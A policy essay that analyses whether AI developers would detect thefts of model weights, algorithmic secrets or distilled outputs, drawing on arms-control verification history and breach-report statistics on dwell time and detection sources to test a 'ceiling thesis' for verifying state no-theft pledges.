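# Would AI developers notice a theft? Breach detection data and the verification of no-theft pledges

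## What a promise not to steal AI needs from detection

A no-theft pledge is a commitment by a state not to steal AI technology from foreign companies or help others steal it. Like an arms control treaty, it would be of little use unless the other side could tell whether the state was keeping it. Diplomats call such checking verification. Verifying a missile treaty largely means counting missiles, while verifying a no-theft pledge means noticing thefts. The robbed company is usually best placed to notice a theft first.

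The companies in question build the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. A pledge could protect developers in any country, although the best-known accusations of 2026 came from Washington and concerned Chinese firms.

### What a thief could take

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run or alter the model without the developer's consent. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how for building better models, often small enough to fit in a document. This difference in size matters for detection because security staff watch egress, i.e., data leaving an organisation's network. Copying out a full set of weights produces a lot of egress, while a few pages describing a training method are hard to pick out from ordinary office traffic.

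A rival can also do without both by using distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This can copy abilities without access to the weights. The rival opens accounts, asks questions in bulk and trains on the replies, so it need not break in. The fullest official account is a US government advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, partly through a grey market of proxies that hide where a customer is. They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the developers' terms of use.

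Whether a no-theft pledge would forbid distillation is disputed. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *美财长放话* (2026), reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called distillation a polite scientific word for stealing at a congressional hearing in September. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that it is a common practice among AI developers worldwide, including American ones. If a pledge left "steal" undefined, the two governments would disagree from the start about whether the distillation already under way is a breach.

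The words "help others steal" also need careful definition. A government plainly breaks its promise if it orders an intrusion, lends the intruders its tools or passes what they stole to a domestic company. But if it only knows that a private firm is stealing and lets the firm continue, it has arguably kept its promise, unless the pledge also requires it to intervene.

### Whether any government has made such a pledge

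As of early December 2026, no government appears to have made or publicly proposed a no-theft pledge for AI. The nearest precedent, the 2015 US-China agreement on commercial cyber theft, predates today's AI models.

In 2026 the United States and China negotiated mostly about AI dangers other than theft, and none of the commitments described here concerns theft. In May, presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart official AI talks, dormant since 2024, amid hopes of a common view on biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, attacks on national infrastructure and models that escape control (*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, 2026). At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Before their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November,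 Bessent said that the two sides would also share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Some other documents from the year are closer in subject. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that in July the United States and China signed an Asia-Pacific statement on open-source AI, which calls in general terms for respect for intellectual property rights but names no forbidden act. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United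 States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. That is an agreement among potential victims to protect their own technology, whereas a no-theft pledge would have to come from a potential thief. Washington has also threatened sanctions, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported in July.

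Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in September that a US-China deal on AI could fit on a single page. A promise not to steal would take only a sentence, but each government would have difficulty checking afterwards whether the other had kept it.

### Missiles and copies

Cold War negotiators built verification around things that are hard to hide. Gottemoeller (2020), a former US negotiator of the 2010 New START treaty with Russia, explains in *The New START Verification Regime* that earlier agreements focused on missiles, submarines and bombers because an adversary could count such large objects even from space. States count them with their own satellites, radars and aircraft, which are known as national technical means. They have also agreed not to obstruct one another's view, so Russia, in Gottemoeller's example, will not drape nets over its mobile missiles.

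A missile beyond the permitted number is an object in a particular place, and a state that wants to rely on it has to test it. The United States discovered by monitoring flight tests that Russia's 9M729 cruise missile violated the INF Treaty, the 1987 US-Soviet ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Gottemoeller notes that inspectors stationed at Russia's missile plant in Votkinsk would have missed the violation because Russia built the 9M729 elsewhere.

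A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place and working, so nothing is missing from the owner's systems. The thief gains a file on a disk, which satellites can't detect because a data centre looks the same from orbit whatever its disks hold. Most traces of the theft are in the victim's own records of who signed in, which machine read which file, and how much data left the network. Those records are usually the first evidence of a theft, and for a time they may be the only evidence outside the thief's possession.

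The logs also belong to a private company, which decides what to record and how long to keep it. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* describes gathering evidence as the first task of monitoring, and says the United States is far ahead of other countries in the satellites and sensors used to do it. A government monitoring a no-theft pledge could not rely on that advantage in the same way, because it would depend on the company's log files.

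States have missed missiles too. In early 1990, the United States discovered that three Eastern European countries held SS-23s, a type that the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate (Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). The Soviets had not declared these 72 missiles, and the United States found out because East Germany publicly announced that it was getting rid of its own.

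### The standard of effective verification

US arms control customarily requires detection good enough for effective verification. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, gave this standard its best-known wording during the Senate's 1988 hearings on the INF Treaty. As Hafemeister quotes him, the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond effectively and thereby "deny the other side the benefit of the violation."

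In a speech of December 1987, preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile on their territory. Only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same access to American sites. Senator Jesse Helms pressed the point at the hearings, citing intelligence data that the Soviets might have up to 300 more missiles than the 650 they had declared. Nitze argued, as Belcher reported in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (1988), that a hidden force would steadily lose its value because, without flight tests, the Soviets would come to doubt that their missiles worked.

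This argument does not apply to stolen AI. A copied model runs as well as the original from the first day, and the thief can test it indoors. The stolen copy loses value as newer models overtake it, but so does the developer's own copy.

How many violations a monitor can acceptably miss depends on the context. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* observes that a modest margin of error was perhaps tolerable when each superpower had 30,000 warheads, but that the margin has to be quite small in efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. Theft of weights looks more like the spread of nuclear weapons, because a single success can hand over an entire model. Hafemeister also records a criterion that Secretary of State James Baker added in 1992, that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations even where they present no immediate risk. This criterion fits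 distillation better, because several million questions put to a chatbot may justify an accusation even though no single question would.

Two parts of Nitze's formula are difficult to apply to AI. Nobody has settled which thefts would count as militarily significant, and arms control experience suggests that this question needs an answer. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly breached the treaty limiting missile defences, yet Hafemeister judged that it had no military significance. The theft of an obsolete model might also be militarily insignificant.

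The other difficulty is detecting a theft in time. A state that catches a hidden missile early can demand its destruction or deploy a counterweight, but nobody can be confident of recovering every copy of a stolen file. On a strict reading, then, detection "in time" would have to come while the file is still being copied. On a looser reading, a response weeks later can still close the security gap before the thief returns for the next model, or impose sanctions heavy enough to outweigh the gain from the theft. Both readings depend on how quickly the intrusion is detected, which is usually measured by dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's first access and the first detection.

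Detection probability combines the two concerns, since it is the chance that a violation, if a state commits one, is discovered within a stated time. A low detection probability means that a theft would probably go undetected for that long, not that thefts are common. The time limit matters because discovering a theft after five years is too late for anyone who needed to respond in the first month. Nitze's standard sets no figure for this probability, although nuclear safeguards inspectors work to numerical goals.

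### From a theft to a proven violation

Proving that a theft violated the pledge takes four steps: (1) someone detects the intrusion; (2) someone recognises it as a theft of AI technology; (3) those who monitor the pledge learn of it; and (4) they attribute it to a state.

Security firms sort intrusions by how the victim first learned of them. In internal detection, the victim finds the first evidence itself. In external notification, an outsider such as a government agency or a security firm is the first to tell the victim. In adversary notification, the intruder reveals the intrusion, usually through a ransom demand. A state that had promised not to steal would have strong reason to hide a theft, so adversary notification would seldom expose a violation of the pledge.

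A company may detect a compromised laptop without recognizing that a training method was stolen. If its logs do not cover the place where researchers keep their documents, investigators may be able to conclude only that someone could have read them. Distillation is hard to recognize because the traffic looks like ordinary customer use. NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for signs such as new accounts that go straight to maximum use. They also advise sharing these observations with other providers, because the accused companies deliberately spread their requests so that no single provider would detect the campaign.

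The company must then tell someone. It may hesitate for fear of alarming customers and investors or inviting lawsuits. Missile treaties largely avoid this problem because the analysts who read the satellite pictures work for the government that signed the treaty.

Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and on whose behalf. Because a pledge binds a state, tracing a theft to a company or a group of hackers is not enough. In the advisory of September 2026, for example, the agencies name six firms and list the American models that several of them copied. But their only claim about the Chinese government is that it was likely aware, which is not the same as stealing or helping to steal.

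Even officials within the accusing government can disagree about evidence of this kind. In 1987, when Hafemeister was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, six parts of the US government split three to three over whether the Soviets had probably broken a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The dispute depended largely on a correction for the geology of the test sites. President Reagan broke the tie in favour of the accusation, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew it in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site. Hafemeister believes that politics drove the original decision, so he is not a neutral witness, but the reversal is documented.

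Each of the four steps can work only on the cases the previous one passed along, so failure at any step prevents a violation from being proven. If nobody detects the intrusion, there is nothing to recognise, report or attribute. If the company detects it but mistakes it for ordinary crime, the monitors may never hear of it. If the monitors have a complete account of the theft but cannot connect it to a state, the accused government will deny everything and the pledge will formally remain unbroken. The share of thefts that end as proven violations therefore cannot exceed the share of cases that get through the weakest step, and it will normally be smaller because every step loses some cases.

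### The ceiling thesis

The ceiling thesis applies this reasoning to the first step. According to this thesis, the chance of catching a violation of a no-theft pledge can't exceed the chance that the victim notices the theft. If AI developers would notice only a third of a capable state's thefts, then on this view no inspectorate, diplomatic hotline or team of investigators could raise the detection probability above a third, because nobody would ever learn of the other thefts.

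One reply is that detection does limit how well a no-theft pledge can be verified, but that the limit is higher for AI developers than general breach statistics suggest. Those statistics cover organisations of many kinds, while a leading developer has a small number of extremely valuable files and the means to watch them closely. It can also hire a red team, security staff who attack the organisation as a real intruder would, to test its defences and find out what its monitoring misses.

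A more radical reply is that people other than the victim can also detect a theft. An intelligence service might see the stolen files arrive on the thief's network, or learn of the operation from an informant. A security firm investigating one break-in might find traces of another, and researchers might notice that a new foreign model resembles an older one too closely for coincidence. If outsiders find thefts that victims would have missed, the overall detection rate is higher than the victims' own, and the pledge could be easier to verify than one would expect from any single company's records.

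## What annual breach reports show about dwell time and who finds intrusions

The ceiling thesis depends on how often victims notice an intrusion, and much of the public evidence on this comes from the firms that companies call in after a break-in. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, covers investigations from 2025. The median dwell time in those cases was 14 days, and victims found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time. The median for espionage cases was 122 days, so the overall figures are a poor guide to how often, or how soon, an AI developer would notice theft by a state.

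### Whose cases, and when the clock runs

Mandiant counts only its own investigations. Its clients are organisations that knew or suspected that someone had broken in, so the figures omit intrusions that nobody found and may not represent companies in general. The latest edition covers what the firm calls targeted attack activity, identified between 1 January and 31 December 2025, and draws on more than 500,000 hours of work. The firm does not give the number of cases, but its breakdown of dwell times implies that there were more than 400. The smallest group, intrusions that lasted five years or more, makes up 0.2% of the total, and with 400 cases or fewer, even one case would round to at least 0.3%.

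Investigators reconstruct the start of an intrusion from the earliest trace of malicious activity that they can find and date. If the intruder has wiped the early traces, or the victim's systems have overwritten them, the recorded dwell time will be too short. Dwell time ends when the company learns of the intrusion, whether from an alert by its own software, a call from the police or a ransom note.

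Dwell time is measured without regard to when, or whether, the intruder stole data. A dwell time of 14 days is compatible with a theft on the first day, on the last day or not at all. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40% of its 2025 investigations.

The figures on who finds intrusions also depend only on who first noticed signs of a break-in. If the police pass on a vague warning and the company then does all the work of finding the intruder, the case still counts as external notification.

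The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, the American telecommunications company, uses a much broader sample. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025, with records from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and cyber insurers. Verizon converts the records into VERIS, a shared vocabulary for describing incidents, so that it can count cases from different sources together, but it says that "bias undoubtedly exists" in the sample. The report's executive summary doesn't include discovery times or methods. The most useful Verizon source for those is an older study of espionage.

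### The figures for 2025

Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. Over the same period, the share of intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 43% to 52%, while the share that outsiders reported fell from 43% to 34%. Intruders revealed the other 14% in both years. In 2025, the median was 9 days for intrusions that victims found, 25 days for those that outsiders reported (26 in one of Mandiant's charts) and 7 days for those that the intruder revealed.

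An outsider can be the first to find an intrusion only if the victim has not already found it, so external notifications include many of the better-hidden cases. The gap between 9 and 25 days therefore does not mean that the police or security firms are slower than corporate security teams. Anyone who hopes that outsiders will catch what AI developers miss should still expect the warning to come later. How much later varies a good deal from year to year. The external median was only 11 days in 2024, and in the Asia-Pacific region it rose from 10 days to 38.

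The regional samples appear to be small. The Asia-Pacific percentages for 2025 are consistent with a set of 51 cases, and a few long intrusions can shift the median of a set that size.

How closely a company is watching also makes a difference. In one case Mandiant describes, a user downloaded a doctored version of a popular program for logging in to remote computers. The criminals behind it passed their access to a ransomware group, which stole a large volume of customer data and encrypted the company's systems. While Mandiant was helping the company recover, the same criminals got in again through another doctored program and passed their access to a different group. This time the security staff, who were on high alert, removed the intruders within two hours. The case is some evidence that a developer that watches its systems closely will do better than the average victim. But the second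 group moved between machines and created new accounts, which is conspicuous behavior that a careful spy would try to avoid.

The median dwell time was 122 days both for intrusions that Mandiant judged to be espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get jobs at foreign companies and earn money for the regime. Several of these workers went undetected for more than a year. Their cases are relevant to AI developers because an employee already has a password and a reason to be on the network. The comparison is loose, though, because these workers want to keep getting paid for as long as possible, while someone sent to copy a particular file could leave as soon as they had it.

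### How much ransomware explains

Ransomware is an obvious explanation for the low overall median. Ransomware operators encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to reveal themselves. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, intruders notified the victim of 44% of intrusions, victims detected 41% themselves, and outsiders reported 15%. The median dwell time was nine days overall and five when the intruder notified the victim.

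| Mandiant cases, 2025 | Internal detection | External notification | Adversary notification | Detected within a week | Detected after more than six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 34% | 14% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Ransomware | 41% | 15% | 44% | 48.1% | 3.7% |
| Everything else | 53% | 37% | 10% | 40.5% | 12.9% |

Ransomware lowers the median, but its effect is limited because it made up only 13% of the cases. Half of all intrusions were discovered by day 14, and about 78% of the ransomware cases were discovered within 30 days. Even if all of those ransomware cases were discovered by day 14, about 46% of the other cases must have been too. The median without ransomware was therefore probably under three weeks, far below 122 days.

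Other kinds of intrusion must account for most of the gap. In another 10% of Mandiant's cases, criminals stole data and threatened to publish it without encrypting anything. Only about 40% of adversary notifications come from ransomware cases. In September 2025, for example, criminals claiming to belong to the CL0P extortion gang emailed companies to say that they had stolen documents from their Oracle business software. Mandiant traced the successful break-ins to August. A state that wanted only the documents would not have emailed the companies.

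Many other intrusions probably end before the intruder's purpose is clear. Mandiant judged 41% of the groups it encountered in 2025 to be after money and 16% to be spies, but could not assign a goal to 37%. If a security team expels a spy on the second day, there may be too little evidence for anyone to recognise espionage, and the case ends up among the unknowns. The cases labelled as espionage would then lean towards long ones, and their median of 122 days would overstate how long a detected spy typically lasts. Lost traces have the opposite effect, because they make long intrusions look shorter. Nobody can tell from the published figures which effect is larger, so the median supports only a rough estimate of some months.

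The mix of cases matters even more in Verizon's sample, where ransomware accounted for 48% of breaches. In the information sector, the industry group closest to an AI developer's business, attackers wanted money in 84% of breaches and were spying in 16%. An average across all those breaches would mostly reflect how companies discover extortion.

Mandiant groups espionage with all other non-ransomware intrusions when it reports who first detected them. In that group, victims found 53% of intrusions, outsiders reported 37% and intruders revealed 10%. Excluding the cases that intruders revealed, victims found 59%. This is Mandiant's closest figure for thieves who keep quiet, but it still combines spies with fraudsters and with intruders whose purpose nobody established. Since spies take more care to stay hidden, the victims' share for espionage alone could well be lower.

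### BRICKSTORM and the missing logs

The longest dwell times in recent reports come from a campaign that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that gives an intruder lasting remote access to a machine. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, attribute the campaign to groups they suspect of links to China. Since March 2025, Mandiant had responded to intrusions at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies, where the intruders had gone undetected for an average of 393 days.

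The intruders went undetected for that long partly because they put BRICKSTORM on network appliances, such as the devices that let employees connect from home. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches individual computers for suspicious behaviour, but it does not run on many of these appliances, and security teams often leave them out of their inventories and central logs. The intruders probably used BRICKSTORM to capture valid passwords. They used these passwords to move on to the servers that manage a company's virtual machines (simulated computers, many of which can share one physical machine).

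From there, in at least two cases, they copied entire virtual machines that held passwords and other credentials. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran and the intruders could read the files at leisure.

Several of the intruders' actions resemble what a thief of AI technology would do. Yoder and colleagues found that in multiple cases the intruders logged in to the victim's internal code store with legitimate credentials and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP archives. They also read the email of developers and system administrators at some victims. An AI company's algorithmic secrets may well be in these places, and a download made with legitimate credentials can register as ordinary work in a monitoring system.

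In several cases the intruders removed BRICKSTORM before anyone found it, and investigators learned of it only from old backups. At one company, the intruders installed a new copy after the investigation had begun and set it to wait months before making contact. Intruders may therefore still have access after a victim detects them, which matters if the purpose of early detection is to close the security gap before the thief returns for the next model.

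The mean of 393 days isn't directly comparable to the median of 122, because a few very long intrusions can greatly raise a mean. For example, three intrusions of 60, 119 and 1,000 days have a mean of 393 days but a median of 119. Mandiant reports that some BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted several years, so the typical one may have been shorter than the mean suggests. The mean also covers only one campaign, which investigators singled out partly because it was so hard to detect.

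The BRICKSTORM intrusions outlasted many victims' records. According to Mandiant, many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money. If an intrusion is discovered on day 393, the BRICKSTORM average, a 90-day log misses roughly the first 303 days. Some organisations keep logs for 360 days, which would still miss the first month. EDR systems typically keep detailed records for only 7 to 30 days, although they often keep alerts for 180 days or more. Mandiant recommends keeping records of administrators' activity on network devices for at least one year, which is about four weeks too short for the average BRICKSTORM case.

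The problem extends beyond BRICKSTORM. The median espionage case in 2025 lasted 122 days, so logs kept for 90 days would not have covered the start of at least half of that year's espionage cases.

The early weeks of an intrusion matter most for proving how the intruder got in, and perhaps also what they took. Verizon's *2020–2021 Cyber-Espionage Report* found that in 88% of espionage breaches, data began to leave within minutes to weeks of the first compromise. If a spy takes the most valuable file early and stays for a year, the record of that theft will be among the first to disappear. A spy who keeps stealing will leave later traces, and other records sometimes survive. Yoder and colleagues recommend searching the user access log on Windows servers, which often goes back much further than the ordinary event logs.

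A company in this position knows that someone broke in but not what they copied. The executive edition of the same annual report, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), warns that such a company may have to assume the worst and disclose it. Disclosure may be prudent towards customers, but it is weak evidence that a government violated a no-theft pledge. The accused government could answer that the company has shown only an opportunity to steal. An intrusion can therefore count as an internal detection in the statistics even if no one can recognise it as a theft of AI technology.

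### The fall since 2011

The overall median was once far higher. For cases from 2011, the earliest in Mandiant's series, it was more than a year, and victims found only 6% of intrusions themselves.

| Year of the cases | Median dwell time (days) | Share found by the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 53% |
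| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

Dwell time fell in almost every year until 2023, while the victims' share rose steeply until 2017 and has since moved up and down without a clear direction. In *M-Trends 2026*, a post that launched the report, Kutscher (2026) interprets the latest rise as a sign that organisations are getting better at seeing what happens on their own networks. This may be true, but the table offers little support for it, because the share was higher in five earlier years. Large swings are also common within regions. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the victims' share jumped from 41% to 60% in a single year, which is more likely to reflect a change in the cases than a sudden improvement in security.

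The fall in dwell time has at least two possible causes. Defenders may have become faster, or the cases may have shifted towards intrusions that come to light quickly anyway. Victims finding more intrusions themselves explains little of the fall, at least since 2015. They found 47% of intrusions in 2015 and 52% in 2025, while median dwell time fell from 56 days to 9 for intrusions that victims found and from 320 days to 25 for those that outsiders reported.

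A change in the mix of cases can move the median dwell time. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days in 2025 largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers, and espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups it encountered that year. A growing share of extortion cases could likewise have lowered the median earlier. The proportion of intrusions detected within a week rose from 15% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, which could reflect a larger share of fast-moving crime, better detection, or both.

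There is also some evidence of real improvement. Adding quick cases to a sample lowers the median but does not change the proportions among the slow ones. Among intrusions that lasted longer than a month, the share that lasted more than six months fell from 47% in 2018 to 30% in 2025, or 32% with ransomware excluded. Long intrusions are therefore ending sooner, unless investigators have become less able to tell when they began. Companies have also bought better tools since 2018, and Mandiant considers monitoring of ordinary computers and servers increasingly effective.

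Spies have responded by moving to machines that those tools do not cover, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did. The fall from 416 days to 14 may therefore not apply to the intruders an AI developer most needs to worry about. Mandiant's long series has no separate figures for espionage, so it cannot show whether the median dwell time for espionage has fallen.

### Verizon's espionage cases

Verizon's study of espionage helps fill this gap, although it is older. It covers 1,580 espionage breaches from the 2014 to 2020 editions of Verizon's annual report. States or state-affiliated groups were behind 93% of those whose perpetrators Verizon could classify, and 73% of the breaches exposed secrets rather than customer records or payment details. In both respects, these breaches are closer to the theft of AI technology than those in a general breach report.

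Verizon knew the time to discovery for only 125 of these breaches, or 8%. It measures this time from the first compromise to when the victim learns of the incident. Discovery took years in 39% of the 125 cases, months in 30%, weeks in 14%, days in 13%, and hours or less in 4%. The median case therefore took months, which is consistent with Mandiant's figure of 122 days for 2025. The two samples come from different periods and different investigators, so their rough agreement makes both somewhat more credible.

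The 39% that took years deserves more caution because these breaches happened when dwell times were generally much longer than they are now. Nobody knows whether the 8% with a recorded discovery time resemble the other 92%. Investigators may find short intrusions easier to date because the traces are still fresh, or they may work harder to date long and notorious ones. Even if the 125 cases were a random sample, the share that took months or years could plausibly be between about 61% and 77%. The figures are good evidence that discovery of espionage commonly took months or longer, but they cannot give a precise rate for today.

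Verizon also lists the most common ways espionage breaches were discovered: suspicious traffic (48%), antivirus software (23%) and an emergency response team (7%). The label "suspicious traffic" does not make clear who noticed the breach. It could describe a security team that sees odd connections leaving its own network, or equally an outsider who sees them arriving somewhere else and tells the victim. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, took it to mean that the companies themselves had noticed something, and reported that half of espionage breaches are found this way.

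VERIS, the vocabulary behind the figures, marks each discovery method as internal or external. *Topic Specific Guidance*, a set of notes for people who code incidents, describes a case from 2014 that shows how strictly Verizon applied this distinction. A company had bought antivirus software but had not kept it up to date. The antivirus vendor noticed malicious activity from the company's network by other means and warned the company. Verizon's team refused to code this as a discovery by antivirus because the detection had not been internal.

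The same notes count detection by a monitoring service as external, even though the company may well be paying for that service. A developer that outsources its monitoring could therefore detect a theft through a service it hired and still appear in the statistics as a victim that learned of the intrusion from an outsider.

The 23% for antivirus software can therefore count as internal detection. The espionage study doesn't label "suspicious traffic" as internal or external, and the share of breaches that victims found themselves depends heavily on which it is. If it is internal, victims found at least 71% of the espionage breaches with a known discovery method. If it is external, and the emergency response teams were outsiders too, victims found between 23% and 45% of them. Under the ceiling thesis, violations of a no-theft pledge could usually come to light in the first case, but in the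 second most would go unnoticed unless outsiders detected them.

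## What breach statistics cannot count

Every percentage in a breach report describes intrusions that somebody detected. Mandiant's shares for victims, outsiders and intruders add up to 100%, so they exclude intrusions that nobody noticed. Treating the victims' share, 52% in 2025, as the chance that a company would notice a theft assumes that every intrusion is eventually detected.

### From detected intrusions to all intrusions

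Let *s* be the share of detected intrusions that victims found first, and let *D* be the fraction of all intrusions that anyone ever detects. Victims are then the first to find a fraction *s* × *D* of all intrusions. Since *D* is at most 1, this fraction cannot exceed *s*.

| Fraction of all intrusions ever detected (*D*) | Victims find first, if *s* = 52% | Victims find first, if *s* = 60% |
|---|---|---|
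| 100% | 52% | 60% |
| 50% | 26% | 30% |
| 20% | 10% | 12% |

The values of *D* are only examples. If *D* were 20%, victims would be the first to find about one intrusion in ten, even though they were the first to find half of those in the report.

The right-hand column leaves out the cases that intruders revealed, because a state that is spying does not send a ransom note. That leaves 86 of every 100 cases, of which victims found 52 (about 60%) and outsiders found 34 (about 40%). The victims' share rises from 52% only because the total is smaller, so the increase does not show that victims are better at catching spies.

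*D* must also change, because it now covers only intruders who keep quiet. Suppose 100 of 200 intrusions are detected, 14 of them because the intruder revealed them. If those 14 intruders had kept quiet and nobody else had noticed them, *D* would have been 43% instead of 50%. Victims would still have found 26% of all intrusions, whether calculated as 60% of 43% or 52% of 50%.

The product *s* × *D* covers only the intrusions that victims find first, while *D* is the chance that anyone detects an intrusion. If *s* is 60% and *D* is 50%, victims are first to find 30% of all intrusions and outsiders are first to find 20%. The strict form of the ceiling thesis holds only if victims would eventually have found all of that 20% themselves.

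*s* is also a poor measure of how alert victims are, because it depends partly on how much outsiders find. Suppose victims find 30 of every 100 quiet intrusions first and outsiders find 20. If intelligence agencies improve and outsiders find another 20 that would have stayed hidden, *s* falls from 60% to 43%, even though victims still find 30.

### Cases missing from the sample

Mandiant's 52% comes from companies that hired an outside firm. A company whose own staff catch an intruder on the first day may never hire one, so client samples can understate internal detection. Suppose that for every 100 cases in the sample, similar companies caught another 100 intruders without help. Victims would then have found 152 of 200 detected intrusions, or 76%. If *D* were 80%, they would be the first to find 61% of all intrusions, more than the supposed maximum of 52%. To calculate the bound for a group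 of companies, *s* has to come from that same group.

Some evidence suggests that the way a case reaches a security firm affects the statistics. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that the British security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. The median dwell time was five days when a client called in Sophos' incident-response team, and two days when Sophos already monitored the customer's network. Some of this gap may exist because companies that pay for monitoring are more careful in general. Most of the organisations were also much smaller than a leading AI developer, with 84% employing fewer than 1,000 people.

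Other gaps in the sample make victims look better at detecting breaches than they are. A company with no monitoring may never learn that it needs help. If the police warn it and it ignores the warning or wipes the affected machine, the statistics omit that external notification. Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* that incident-response data overrepresent large organisations because small ones often can't afford the service.

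A company may also catch one intruder and miss another. Kaspersky's *Missed incidents, persistent threats, and response gaps* describes the Russian security company's searches of clients' networks in 2025. One client, a midsize company, had contained a serious intrusion and wanted to know whether anything else was wrong. The searches found several other infections on machines outside the original investigation. One server was running a live remote-control connection, and another downloaded a fresh copy of a malicious script whenever staff deleted it. Breach statistics could count the original intrusion as a success for the victim while the other infections went unnoticed.

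The bound is also limited because it reflects only who found the intruder first. A company that the police warned in March might have found the intruder itself in June. The share of intrusions that victims would find without help therefore lies between *s* × *D* and *D*. For quiet intruders, if *D* is 50%, the range is 30% to 50%. The later discoveries might still come too late for effective verification, which requires time to respond.

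### Late discovery

Breach reports leave out intrusions that are still undetected when the reporting period ends, and long intrusions are the most likely to be left out. Suppose intruders break into five companies on 1 September 2025, and the companies detect them after 10, 30, 90, 200 and 400 days. A report covering detections up to 31 December includes only the first three cases, so its median dwell time is 30 days, while the median for all five is 90 days.

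The missing two cases would appear in the report for 2026, because Mandiant sorts cases by the year of the investigation. If the number of intruders and their stealth stayed the same every year, cases surfacing from earlier years would roughly make up for recent ones still hidden. But when long intrusions are becoming more common, the reported dwell time is too short. Suppose 100 intrusions began in 2024 and 200 in 2025, and that in each year companies detected half of them within days and the other half after a year. The report for 2025 would contain 100 quick cases and 50 slow ones, so slow cases would make up a third of the report but half of the intrusions.

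The BRICKSTORM campaign shows that breach statistics miss intrusions that are still undetected when the data closes. Its intrusions went undetected for an average of 393 days. Any intrusion discovered in 2025 after more than a year was already under way when the 2024 data closed, so the 2024 median of 11 days left it out.

Breaches reach databases of public disclosures after a further delay, between discovery and disclosure. *The Dark Web and Capital Markets* (Brau, Itkonen and colleagues, 2025) examined 977 disclosed breaches from 2019 to 2025, of which only 385 included the date the company first learned of the breach. Those companies took an average of 42 days to discover the breach and another 89 to disclose it.

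Insurers face a similar problem with late claims. They use the delays in earlier years' claims to estimate how many are still to come. The same method could correct breach statistics for intrusions that are discovered late, but not for those that are never discovered.

### Estimating what nobody found

Statisticians can use capture-recapture, a method first developed for counting animals, to estimate what every observer missed. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them and later makes a second catch. If few fish in the second catch have marks, the lake must hold many more than the biologist has seen.

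The method also works with two inspectors looking for faults in the same products. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the three counts it needs: defects that only the first inspector found, defects that only the second found, and defects that both found. If the inspectors work independently, multiplying the first two counts and dividing by the third gives an estimate of how many defects both missed.

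Breach reports do not supply these figures, because they record only who found an intrusion first. Once the police have warned a company, nobody can observe whether it would have found the intruder anyway. The figures depend heavily on how many intrusions both the victim and an outsider would have found. Both columns below fit the same published result, in which victims were first in 52 cases and outsiders in 34.

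| Hypothetical detected cases | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the victim would have found | 26 | 47 |
| Only an outsider would have found | 17 | 31 |
| Both would have found | 43 | 8 |
| Estimated number that both missed | 10 | 182 |
| Resulting *D* | 89% | 32% |

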